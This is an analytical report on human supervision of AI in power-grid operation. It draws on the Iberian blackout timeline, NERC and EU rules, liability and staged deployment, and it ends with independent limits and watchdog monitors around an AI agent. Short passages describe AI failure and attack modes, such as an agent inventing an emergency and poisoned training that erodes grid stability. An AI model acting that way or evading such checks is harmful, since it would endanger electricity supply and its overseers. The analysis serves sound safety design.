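The early times and actions in this table come mainly from Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Red Eléctrica is the Spanish system operator, so it has an interest in who is blamed. The times from 12:32:57 onward come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and an earlier presentation of the panel's work.

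| Time | Event | Time for people to act |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Red Eléctrica decides not to replace an unavailable generating unit | Hours |
| 12:03–12:07 | First large oscillation; operators connect lines and reduce exports | Minutes, and the measures work |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second large oscillation; operators take similar measures | Minutes, and the measures work |
| 12:22–12:32 | Voltage rises; operators connect reactors and request a gas-fired power station | Enough for some reactors, too little for the power station |
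| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Exports to France fall and voltage rises further | Less than a minute, too little for the remaining reactors |
| 12:32:57 | Loss of 355 MW in Granada | 19 seconds until the next loss |
| 12:33:16 | Loss of 727 MW in Badajoz | About a second until the next |
| 12:33:17 | Loss of 928 MW in five provinces | None |
| 12:33:19–12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and the grid collapses | None |
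| Rest of the day and the night | Restoration | Hours |

Red Eléctrica had the most time when deciding whether to replace the generating unit. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) explains that a unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica concluded from its security studies that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. *Spain's government blames huge blackout on grid regulator and private firms* (BBC News) reports that Spain's minister for ecological transition, Sara Aagesen, later said the company should have switched on another thermal power station.

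The people who made that decision had time and authority, but their information was incomplete. In its daily calculations, Red Eléctrica (2025) always assumed that generators would meet their legal obligations, but some absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. According to pv magazine, operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. Whether one more power station would have prevented the blackout is still disputed. Red Eléctrica attributes the blackout more to the generators that failed to control voltage as required.

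In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, operators had time to act, and they stopped two oscillations by following a protocol agreed with France. But the measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. During the oscillations, voltage had fallen as low as 375 kilovolts (kV) on the 400 kV network, so the operators had disconnected reactors that they would need again minutes later. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) names "overlooked interactions between power system oscillations and voltage stability" as the direct cause. Each action made sense for the problem on the screen, so the weak point was the understanding of how oscillations and voltage affected each other.

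The operators also had no alternative that was fast enough. Once voltage had begun to rise, they asked for power stations that could control it actively, but the one they chose needed an hour and a half to start. To have it running by 12:32, they would have had to give the order by 11:02, an hour before the first large oscillation. The expert panel dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, although they were within the normal range, while Red Eléctrica says that nothing significant happened before noon. An operator would have had to order the power station to start in response to a weak signal or as a precaution.

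At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. ENTSO-E says that operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching requires processing time. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also considers manual operation too slow for these events. The usual readings gave no clear warning either. According to ENTSO-E (2025), oscillations had stopped and grid conditions were within their normal ranges at the moment of the incident. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on this network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, and Spanish rules required generators to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour. This left a small gap between an acceptable voltage and one at which generators might disconnect, and some disconnected too early.

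The grid collapsed within 27 seconds of the first loss of generation. According to Gouverneur, the collapse could no longer be stopped after the third group of losses, which left about 21 seconds to prevent it. In that time, an operator would have had to recognise a kind of blackout that had never happened in Europe, choose a remedy and carry it out. Only equipment already set up to respond automatically could have helped.

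Operators could not have stopped the collapse at 12:33:17, but restoration again gave them hours to make decisions. It took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Spain restarted with power from France and Morocco, and later from its own power stations that could start without outside supply. Portugal began with two such stations and then received help from Spain.

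### Empty approvals, late overrides and dependence

A company can restore supervision even after approval becomes a formality, the point at which some people would say supervision ends. In the capacity example, with its 48 unexamined approvals an hour, the company could do this by slowing the AI to 12 decisions an hour or hiring more staff. Unexamined approval also does little harm if the decision is easy to reverse. Nor does this test apply to systems that people can only override, because those systems don't require approval.

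Another answer is that supervision stops being meaningful when an override would come too late, as was the case in Spain after 12:32:57. Protection relays also act too fast for anyone to stop, but grids can rely on them because engineers choose the settings beforehand. A late override is a serious problem when nobody has prepared for the case, or when the harm can't be undone.

A third answer is that supervision stops being meaningful when nobody could run the grid without the AI. At that point the company also loses the remedies for the other two problems, because it cannot slow or stop the AI without endangering the electricity supply.

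This kind of dependence can develop even when the company keeps all its operators and they keep all their skills. Suppose a line has a limit of 1,000 MW. Operators who make a new schedule by hand every half hour keep the flow at 850 MW, to leave room for changes in wind and demand. An AI that makes a new schedule every five minutes needs a smaller margin, so the company lets the line carry 970 MW and sells the extra capacity. The company has then used up the margin that manual operation needs. If the AI fails a year later, the operators must immediately cut the flow by 120 MW, using methods that take half an hour.

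Supervision can also stop being meaningful when a control room keeps enough people for normal work but too few for the urgent work that returns if the AI fails. To find out whether it has reached this point, a company has to withdraw the AI in a realistic simulation of a difficult day and see whether the people on shift can keep the grid within its limits, because counting staff isn't enough.

The third answer describes the most serious loss, but it would be a mistake to wait for it, because a company can lose meaningful supervision of single decisions long before the whole grid depends on AI. The test for any one decision is whether the people on shift could have changed the outcome if the AI had been wrong. If they could not, the decision was unsupervised unless someone had supervised it earlier.

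### Why the point differs by task

The order in which the six conditions fail depends on the task. The table shows which condition is most likely to fail first in each of five tasks. These are judgements based on how quickly each task moves and how people do it.

| Task | Time for a person | Condition likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a fast rise in voltage | Seconds to minutes | Time to judge |
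| Trading reserve with other companies | Until an agent signs | Authority |
| Rescheduling power stations | Minutes | Time, as decisions become more frequent |
| Approving maintenance outages | Hours to days | Information from outside the AI |
| Restoring supply after a blackout | Hours | Skill |

An operator who receives a maintenance request the day before has plenty of time to read it, but may have no evidence independent of the AI if the AI found the similar cases, summarised the procedures and calculated the effect on the grid. The company could address this by running the grid study with separate software or having the operator look up one of the procedures directly.

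Restoration gives operators time and usually clear authority, but they rarely practise it. If an AI also takes over routine switching, they lose some of the everyday practice that restoration relies on. Supervision of restoration could then fail years after the company automated switching, even if the restoration procedure had not changed.

The point at which human supervision stops being meaningful can move within a single task, such as voltage control. At 10:30 on the morning of the Iberian blackout, a person could still have ordered another power station to start. By 12:25, the useful choices were adjusting reactors and exports. After 12:32:57, a person could do almost nothing. A rule requiring human approval for all voltage control would preserve a meaningful choice in the morning but prevent a useful automatic response at 12:33.

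For each task, the company needs to work out the last moment when a person can still change the outcome, and schedule the human decision before then. That moment depends on the slowest part of the remedy. If the remedy is to start a power station that takes 90 minutes to come online, the last moment is at least 90 minutes before the problem occurs, even if the operator needs only a minute to decide.

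### Can design, limits and audit take over?

When automation becomes too fast for operators to supervise, supervision arguably moves to the people who design the system, set its limits and audit its results. Engineers, for example, control what protection relays do by choosing their settings. The Iberian blackout also supports this view. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* notes that renewable power stations could have helped to hold down the voltage but were not required to do so. A rule requiring this, adopted years earlier, might have done more than any operator could at 12:33.

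Design works best when engineers know the danger, can specify the right response and can test it. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is harder for an agent than for a relay or a dispatch program. Engineers can freeze a program's settings, test them and keep a record of the approved version. An agent's behavior depends on what it has just read, what it remembers, which tools it can use and which other agents it deals with. They propose that the company approve a range of goals and limits instead of single actions, and review the ways the agent can combine its tools as well as each tool on its own. This gives people something definite to examine, but nobody has yet shown that such a review would cover everything an agent might do on a live grid.

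Limits also protect only against the dangers their designers had in mind. On 28 April, automatic equipment disconnected customers as the frequency fell, as it was designed to do. That helps in most blackouts, but this time voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers raised it further. A power link to France also kept exporting 1,000 MW from the collapsing grid, because operators had put it in a constant-power mode to stop the oscillations.

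Good rules can also arrive late or go unenforced. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had identified the lack of voltage support from renewables and was waiting for regulatory action. ENTSO-E's panel found that many generators' protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, and that conventional generators faced no financial consequence for failing to meet a rule on reactive power. Supervision by design therefore needs someone to update the rules and someone else to test whether the equipment meets them.

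An audit can find a repeated mistake and keep it from happening again, but it cannot reverse a blackout. The final report on the Iberian blackout appeared about 11 months later, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026). Gouverneur describes significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies, and some information was still missing when the panel published its factual report.

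Auditing an agent requires still more records. Grid equipment has recorders that log the order of events to a fraction of a second, but Zhang and colleagues say agents have no equivalent. They propose saving the input data for each decision, along with the documents the agent retrieved, the model version and the random seed, a number that helps reproduce the model's choices. An investigator could use these records to tell whether the agent read a wrong limit or changed a correct one.

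Rare errors are also difficult to find by sampling. At 60 decisions an hour, an AI makes about 43,800 a month, and at the assumed error rate four or five of these are wrong. An auditor who examines 1,000 decisions at random has about a 10 per cent chance of including an error, and the work would take 83 hours. Auditors would do better to examine decisions close to a limit, decisions that changed a limit, and days when the grid behaved unexpectedly.

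Design, limits and audits can replace live approval for fast, repetitive actions with known dangers and a tested response. They can also make live supervision easier by giving operators better displays and wider margins. The company still needs people on shift with the authority and practice to decide which customers to disconnect when no rule covers the situation, and to restore the grid after the software has failed.

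According to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout*, the panel that investigated the blackout called for automatic voltage control that responds faster than human operators can. The panel also called for better real-time monitoring, so that intervention is possible before voltage reaches a critical level.

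## What do the rules require of human operators?

The main rules on control rooms in North America and Europe require a company to have qualified people on duty and hold it responsible for what happens on its grid. They do not require a person to approve each action, and automatic generation control (AGC) has long operated without such approval. The faster automatic voltage control that the panel called for would therefore not conflict with these rules.

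A rule can require a person to be present, to approve an action, to be able to intervene, or to answer for the result. An operator who sits at the desk while software does the work meets the first requirement but may not meet any of the others.

### A certified person at the desk

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces NERC's standards. The main standard on staffing is PER-003-2, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, which FERC approved in 2018. It applies to companies that balance supply and demand, run a transmission network or oversee reliability across a region. They must staff every real-time operating position that affects reliability with people who hold a valid NERC certificate.

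The certificate for regional oversight covers eight areas of competency, including emergencies, voltage, and protection and control. Transmission positions require five and balancing positions require four. None of the areas is specifically about supervising AI.

To prove compliance, a company keeps a list of its positions, its operators' certificates and its work schedules. An auditor can use these records to confirm that a certified operator was on shift, but not that the operator examined anything. If the company fails to put a certified operator in a position, NERC always classes the violation as severe.

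PER-003-2 also sets no minimum number of positions. If AI took over most of the work in a control room with four positions, the company could merge them into one, filled by a certified operator, and still comply.

A second standard, NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2*, requires companies to take a systematic approach to training their operators. Each company must list its own real-time tasks and verify at least once that its operators can perform each one. If a task changes, the company must verify this again within six months. Introducing an AI agent would probably change several tasks and so require new checks. But if those tasks then stay the same, the standard doesn't require the company to check later whether operators can still do the work by hand.

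The 2003 blackout influenced these training rules. The task force that investigated it urged NERC to require training in how to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity", FERC later wrote. FERC directed NERC to require simulators at companies that control a significant share of demand and generation, according to FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014).

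A third standard, TOP-001, requires a company that runs a transmission network to act to keep its area reliable and to ensure that the grid's condition is assessed at least every 30 minutes. Software can carry out the assessment. The company must also give its operators authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment. An operator could therefore refuse to let technical staff take a monitoring tool out of service during a storm.

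### Could software fill the position?

Under the present wording, software almost certainly can't be the certified operator, because it isn't an individual. NERC's glossary defines a "System Operator", its term for the person on shift, as an individual at a control centre who operates the grid or directs its operation in real time.

PER-003-2's one exception allows uncertified staff, such as trainees, to do reliability work under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it. The exception covers "personnel", though a company might argue that an AI agent is in the same situation as a trainee. Companies have never needed the exception for AGC, which they treat as a tool that certified operators use, and they would probably treat an agent the same way.

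The rules are less clear about a company that abolishes its last real-time position and leaves all the work to software. PER-003-2 regulates who fills a position, but does not state outright that every task needs one. Its purpose and the glossary suggest a human operator, so a company would be unwise to do this without a ruling from NERC or FERC.

Commands pose a similar problem. TOP-001 requires power stations to follow an "Operating Instruction" unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a message that an AI agent sends by itself doesn't seem to qualify. Market rules and contracts can still require a power station to follow automatic dispatch signals, but in an emergency a human operator may have to give the order.

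### The European Union's rules for control-room staff

The EU's guideline on electricity transmission system operation, Regulation 2017/1485, is legally binding. It requires each system operator to have a programme to train and certify the employees in charge of real-time operation, and nobody may work unsupervised in the control room without certification. Trainees learn on the job beside an experienced colleague and practise in a simulated control room.

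NERC runs its own certification programme, whereas a European system operator sets the required level of competence and certifies its own staff. The European certificate lasts at most five years. The system operator can extend it and may consider whether the employee has enough practical experience. If an AI agent does most of the switching and scheduling, the system operator will have to decide whether watching it counts as practical experience.

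Like the NERC standards, the guideline is about who works in the control room. It does not require these employees to approve each automatic action.

### When grid AI is high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended for use as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For infrastructure, an explanatory passage in the Act narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function.

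A program that disconnects overloaded equipment would fit this description. A demand forecast would probably not, although a bad forecast can contribute to a shortage. A congestion recommender is harder to classify, because it protects lines from overload but only by advising operators. The Act also exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment. A developer that relies on this exemption must document its reasons.

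For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action an AI system takes on a grid. Its strictest provision, which requires two people to verify a result, applies only to certain systems that identify people from their bodies or faces. The company using the system must ensure that overseers have the competence, training, authority and support they need, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

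These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include electricity supply. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. A system already in service when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

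### Guidance from governments

Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 14 for grids. The energy regulator, Ofgem, sets out good practice in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), updated in May 2026. This guidance supplements existing law and licence conditions, which remain binding. It recommends human oversight from the earliest stage and warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little. It also advises companies to consider whether they will lose skills by introducing AI, and to keep records that explain the basis of the AI's decisions.

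Ofgem holds companies accountable for the consequences of the AI they use, but does not specify which decisions need a person's approval. It argues that detailed rules would have to foresee every situation, which is very difficult when the technology changes quickly. Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy, recommends judging each use of AI by its uncertainty, authority, scale and consequences. A drafting tool whose output an employee checks would then need less assurance than software that acts on the network without prior approval.

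In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes. This advice isn't binding either, but it is firmer than Ofgem's on some points. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, and want people to remain responsible for safety and able to work without the AI.

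### New York's audit

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report twice a year on their use of AI, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The first reports are due within 60 days, by about 16 November. The inquiry has no findings yet, so the "growing dependency" in press coverage is a concern that prompted it rather than a finding.

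The commission wants to know what kinds of AI the utilities use and for what. It already knows that they use AI to inspect equipment, model outages and serve customers. A commission official described the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure as a new category of risk, WXXI News reports. For now, utilities only have to disclose how they use AI, and the commission will use their reports to decide what regulation is needed.

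Other states are also still asking questions. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) found that by August 2026 only Arizona had opened a formal examination. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's regulator to investigate utilities' use of AI. They want details of each AI system and its level of human oversight, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

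### An agent that reschedules every fifteen minutes

Suppose an agent issues a new generation schedule every fifteen minutes under override only. The table shows what each set of rules would require.

| Rules | Person present? | Approval of each schedule? | Ability to intervene? | Answer afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC standards | Yes, a certified operator | No | Yes in effect, because the company must act to keep the grid reliable | Yes, the company |
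| EU operation guideline | Assumes certified staff in the control room | No | Staff must have training for it | Yes, the company |
| AI Act, if high-risk, from December 2027 | Assigned overseers, with no rule on where they sit | No | Yes | Yes, developer and company |
| Ofgem's guidance (not binding) | Recommends oversight | No | Where the risk calls for it | Yes |
| Joint guidance (not binding) | Advises keeping people responsible | Advises a human decision where safety is at stake | Yes | Yes |
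| New York's order | No | No | No | Reports twice a year |

In North America, the agent could run under override as long as a certified operator was at the desk. The company couldn't leave the desk empty overnight and rely on the agent to call someone at home. The assessment required every 30 minutes adds little protection, because the agent could issue a schedule at 6.05 and replace it at 6.20, between assessments at 6.00 and 6.30. Many control rooms check more often than the standard requires.

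In the EU, whether an agent counts as high-risk depends partly on its purpose. If it only looks for the cheapest schedule, and separate software enforces the line limits, its developer could argue that it is not a safety component. That argument is much weaker if the agent itself has to keep the grid within the N-1 rule, because an error could overload a line. A cautious company would treat the second design as high-risk.

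Article 14 would then allow the operator to override the agent, but it would require more than a stop button. If the operator stops the agent at 6.25, the power stations may continue to follow the faulty schedule from 6.20. To stop in a safe state, the system would need a fallback, such as conventional dispatch software that takes over with the official limits. The operator would also need enough time and information to notice the fault, and no court has yet decided how much is enough.

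New York's order probably wouldn't cover this agent. The order applies to utilities, while a separate system operator, NYISO, schedules the state's generation under FERC's supervision.

### Who is liable?

Suppose an operator accepts a recommender's proposal to send more power into a city, but the software has used the wrong line limit. A line overloads, and customers lose power. Under the NERC standards, the company is responsible because it has the duty to keep the grid reliable. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. According to Mondaq, it is an open question whether an AI decision brings the same exposure as a human one, but companies risk penalties for unintentional violations too. The size of a penalty can depend on the company's record, whether it reported the violation itself and whether it had a compliance programme.

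The company may try to recover its losses from the software's supplier, and whether it succeeds will depend largely on their contract. The operator could be disciplined at work and, for gross or repeated negligence, lose their NERC certificate. Much depends on what the operator knew. An operator who accepted the plan just after a colleague telephoned with the correct limit is more at fault than one who had no way to discover the error.

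If the recommender correctly advises disconnecting some customers and the operator refuses, the refusal is not in itself a violation, because none of these rules requires operators to follow software's advice. But the company is still responsible if the grid then fails, and the rejected advice can be used as evidence against it.

In a similar case in New York City in 1977, the advice came from a person. After lightning disconnected several lines, a dispatcher at the state's power pool urged Con Edison's operator to disconnect customers. The operator did not do so in time, and the city lost power. In *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), New York's highest court upheld a jury's finding of gross negligence, and the company had to compensate a grocery chain. The case involved several alleged failings, so it does not show that rejecting good advice is enough for liability.

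Gross negligence mattered because New York utilities are usually not liable to customers for outages caused by ordinary carelessness. Similar limits are common elsewhere in the United States. A customer may therefore get no compensation for an outage even when the operator made a clear mistake.

In Europe, claims against the company depend mainly on national law. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will also make it easier to claim against developers. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The developer remains liable to that person even if an operator accepted the software's bad advice. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not a factory's lost production.

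These rules may make operators more reluctant to reject advice. If an operator rejects a correct warning, the log shows the warning, the time and the refusal, whereas an operator who accepts a wrong proposal is on record as having followed an approved tool. The company can reduce this imbalance by recording operators' reasons whether they accept or reject advice, and by stating in advance that it will support an operator who rejects advice on reasonable grounds, even if the advice turns out to be right.

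## Should grid operation be fully automated, and what would have to be shown first?

Current rules keep qualified people in the control room but let companies decide how much of the work software does. Hardly any researchers, grid companies or security specialists ask for full automation. They mostly disagree about whether people should keep making each decision or only set limits and step in when something goes wrong.

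### The positions

In 2020, Marot and colleagues at RTE argued against a fully autonomous grid. They based their argument on what only people can do "today", so the answer could change. They compared their assistant with the grades of automation for urban railways, which run from manual driving to unattended trains. The assistant comes closest to grade 2, semi-automatic operation.

ERCOT likewise presents machine learning as a way for its operators to make faster and better-informed decisions. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes researchers who want AI used in grid operation with human experts in the loop. NERC's warning about a human in the loop "in name only" also implies that the person should really make the decision.

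Tom Alrich, who blogs about NERC's security standards, argues in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that agents built on language models should never control the main grid. He writes that nobody can read such a model to find out what it will do, or repair it so that a fault never returns. He wants 100 per cent certainty that an agent will not invent an emergency and disconnect a line. Relays and people don't meet that standard either, and a grid that complies with the N-1 rule should survive one false disconnection, but an agent that disconnected several lines at once would be far more dangerous.

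Alrich accepts language models that advise authorised staff. He thinks only naive people would follow bad advice blindly, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that other people do too.

Others want AI to have more authority. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) proposes control systems that continuously analyse all of a grid's data and respond to faults in milliseconds, provided that developers can prove the systems will stay within safe limits. Dalrymple was then directing Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), aims for AI that people can trust with work that now requires human oversight at every step, such as grid balancing. Dalrymple and Ammann have a stake in the idea, since their programme develops the guarantees it would need.

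Zhang and colleagues, who designed A-CPES, want an agent to run the whole operating loop. But even their highest level of autonomy requires staff who can take over. Dalrymple also wants operators to keep monitoring the system.

A middle position is to decide task by task how much autonomy AI should have. Sharma and Pursiainen propose four modes of oversight and consider neither full automation nor a simple human override sufficient. Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory would let AI text customers about outages without review, but would keep an AI system that controls a transmission breaker under human supervision.

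### Forecasts

Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that AI could become a core part of grid planning and operations in the next five to ten years (2030 to 2035). They give no method for this estimate. It doesn't predict full automation, because AI could be a core part of operations while only making forecasts and recommending actions. Their laboratory works on securing such systems, so it has some interest in their adoption, though it wrote the report for the US Department of Energy and not to sell a product.

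Plans in this field can change within months. In June 2025, Dalrymple expected ARIA to award funding that autumn for a facility to produce AI applications with safety guarantees. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), which ARIA published that November, explains why ARIA instead stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning work. General AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved £18 million to mathematical tools with wider uses, and the programme's applications now focus first on cybersecurity.

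ARIA supported its decision with measurements of how well AI does software tasks. These don't show when AI could run a grid, let alone when a company would allow it to. *Separating Capability from Permission* treats an agent's ability as an upper limit on its authority. Within that limit, the company decides how much authority to grant based on the risk, whether it can reverse the agent's actions, and who will be accountable for them.

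### Speed, workload and human error

*NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports events in which demand from data centres and other computing customers fell by more than 1,000 MW within seconds. NERC issued its most serious alert and said such losses can happen faster than operators can respond.

The need for speed in the first few seconds is a good argument for automatic equipment, but not necessarily for AI. Governors already respond to a sudden imbalance, and engineers can test their settings. Zhang and colleagues keep agents out of this part of operation for that reason, whereas Dalrymple wants AI to respond within milliseconds. A learned controller would have to do better than the fixed equipment to justify the extra uncertainty. The need for speed at the start also doesn't settle who should decide what to do an hour later.

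Marot and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the workload is growing too fast for current methods. They expect operators to need 100 to 1,000 times as much data, and want them to use at least twice as many of the grid's options for adjusting flows. But they conclude that operators need a better assistant, not that an agent should take over.

The right conclusion depends on how many decisions still need a person after software has sorted them. In the earlier example, two operators could properly check 12 decisions an hour. They can keep up if an assistant reduces 60 decisions to six that need judgement, but not if 40 still do. In that case, the company needs more staff, a slower cycle or more automation.

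People also make mistakes under pressure. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that stress narrows attention and makes complexity harder to tolerate, and Stewart and colleagues expect overworked operators to misread the state of the grid more often. AI makes mistakes too, and average accuracy on ordinary days wouldn't be enough to compare the two. A fair comparison would give people and AI the same difficult cases and measure how much harm their mistakes cause.

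### Rare events, accountability and shared faults

Sharma and Pursiainen object to full automation mainly because AI handles the kinds of variation it has learned from, while a crisis may go beyond them. An AI system with no adequate rule for a situation may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or act erratically. People can sometimes reinterpret the situation and improvise, as the TenneT operator did when he isolated part of the grid.

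But people can fail in unfamiliar events too, as the operators did in the Iberian blackout. Their failure weakens the claim that a person is a reliable last defence, but it doesn't show that AI would have done better.

Accountability does not by itself require a person to approve every action, because the company is already responsible for what its equipment does. It is harder to decide in advance who should bear the harm when every option is bad. Stewart and colleagues mention a case in Utah in which a woman climbed onto a live transformer and more than 800 homes lost power. Engineers could give an AI system the rule that a short outage is better than a death, but the system would still need information that a person was there, perhaps from a telephone call rather than a grid sensor.

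Control rooms that share software also risk failing together. Suppose the AI in each of two neighbouring control rooms fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If both rooms use the same model and a single fault always disables both, both fail together about once in 2.7 years. Using different models reduces this risk, though the models may still share data or a supplier. Human operators can also share a weakness, such as the same training or the same faulty display.

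### The cost of not using AI

Stewart and colleagues point out that a company also takes a risk when it rejects AI. Faults may take longer to find, outages may last longer, and people may be unable to weigh all the options in time. Their report rates the harm that AI could cause in different uses, and separately rates the consequences of doing without it:

| Use | Harm if the AI goes wrong | Consequence of not using AI |
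|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance needs | Lowest | Low |
| Detecting or locating faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

The first column of ratings is based on the results of ten types of attack or failure, judged by nine criteria, including the size of the outage, danger to life, cost and whether people could still understand the system. In autonomous grid control, for example, false frequency data could make the AI split the grid unnecessarily, and tampering with the AI's training could slowly weaken its ability to keep the grid stable.

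These ratings are more favourable to AI that finds faults than to AI that controls the grid on its own. They are judgements, though, and Stewart and colleagues warn that the same use could be rated differently at another company. Some are also hard to follow. For example, the consequence of not using AI for maintenance is rated "low", although its description includes catastrophic equipment failures.

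The ratings also leave out how often each harm would occur. Suppose autonomous control would save a company €10 million a year, but a serious AI failure would cost €500 million. A failure once in 100 years would cost an average of €5 million a year, which is less than the saving, but a failure once in 20 years would cost €25 million a year, which is more. The decision therefore depends on a failure rate that the company would find very hard to measure.

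### Evidence for each increase in authority

Stewart and colleagues recommend introducing AI in steps. In the first, which they call shadow mode, the AI runs alongside the operators for some months without affecting the grid. Next it recommends actions for operators to approve, and later it may perform specific functions on its own. Before shadow mode, a company can test the AI on past events.

| Step | What the AI may do | What the company can learn | What remains uncertain |
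|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Act only in a simulation | Whether it handles known problems | How it handles new ones |
| Shadow mode | Make proposals that nobody uses | How it copes with live and faulty data | How the grid and the market would respond |
| Approval | Act after a person agrees | Which proposals operators reject, and why | Whether it is safe without their checks |
| Limited authority | Act alone within narrow limits | The real effects of its actions | How it performs outside those limits |
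| Wider authority | Act alone in more situations | How it performs in more varied conditions | How it handles dangers that have not yet occurred |

A replay needs a simulator as well as a recording. Once the AI does something the operators did not do, the recorded flows no longer apply, and the simulator has to calculate what would have followed. Developers also have to keep the test events out of the training data, or the AI may only be repeating answers it has already learned.

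When the AI and the operator choose differently in shadow mode, the disagreement doesn't show which of them was wrong. Engineers can simulate both choices, including with each line failing in turn, and have experienced operators review the cases in which the AI did worse. Shadow mode also misses changes in how market participants behave once the system is live, as happened in the Nordic trial of automatic balancing.

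Stewart and colleagues suggest, as an example of a success criterion, that the AI's recommendations be correct 99 per cent of the time. An agent that reschedules power stations every fifteen minutes makes 96 schedules a day, so at that rate about one a day would be wrong. That might be acceptable if the errors only raised costs slightly, but not if any of them could overload a line into a city. A company therefore needs separate criteria for minor and serious errors.

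An agent might start with limited authority, such as moving up to 50 MW between certain power stations, and get wider limits later. Actions that staff can reverse are the safest to start with. *Separating Capability from Permission* contrasts an agent that edits computer code, where staff can restore the earlier version, with one that sends commands to a chemical process. On a grid, an operator can usually return a power station to its earlier output, but can't undo a blackout.

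Stewart and colleagues would relax some checks as trust grows. Where errors would be serious, it is safer to require evidence from rare conditions, as Zhang and colleagues do.

### Why quiet running proves little

Suppose a dangerous condition occurs on average once in ten years, and its timing is random. The chance that it does not occur during t years of service is

P(none) = e^(−t/10)

| Years of service | Chance that the condition never occurred |
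|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 30 | 5% |

An agent that always fails under a condition that occurs about once in ten years has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through its first year without that failure. If there are 20 such conditions, the agent will face about two of them in an average year, and even an eventful year will leave most of them untested.

One success would not prove much either, since an agent that handles the condition only half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent succeeds at least nine times out of ten, the company would need 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. At one event every ten years, that would take about 290 years.

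Companies can pool their experience. Ten similar grids using the same agent together gain ten years of experience in one year, but there is still a 37 per cent chance that none of them encounters the condition. Companies also learn less from pooling if their grids differ or if each company's agent has built up a different memory.

Simulation can supply the 29 cases in a day, but they need to vary in ways that matter, such as the time of day, the lines out of service and the faulty readings. Stewart and colleagues point out that simulated data often omit unusual cases that nobody thought to include. Inaccuracies in a simulation can also add up to around 10 per cent, so a line that a simulator puts at 95 per cent of its limit could actually be overloaded.

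### Independent limits and fallback

Because testing can't cover everything, the agent also needs limits that it cannot change. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report on using non-AI safety functions around equipment controlled by AI. On a grid, the program that checks the agent's work against the official line limits could also block unsafe instructions. It should take its measurements from a separate source where possible, or one faulty meter could give wrong readings to both it and the agent.

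Stewart and colleagues also recommend a manual off-switch and a "watchdog", software that monitors the AI's input data and processing time and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. If the AI's output goes outside normal bounds or its confidence is low, control should pass to people or to simpler backup software. The other checks must not depend on the AI's confidence, because the AI can be confident and wrong.

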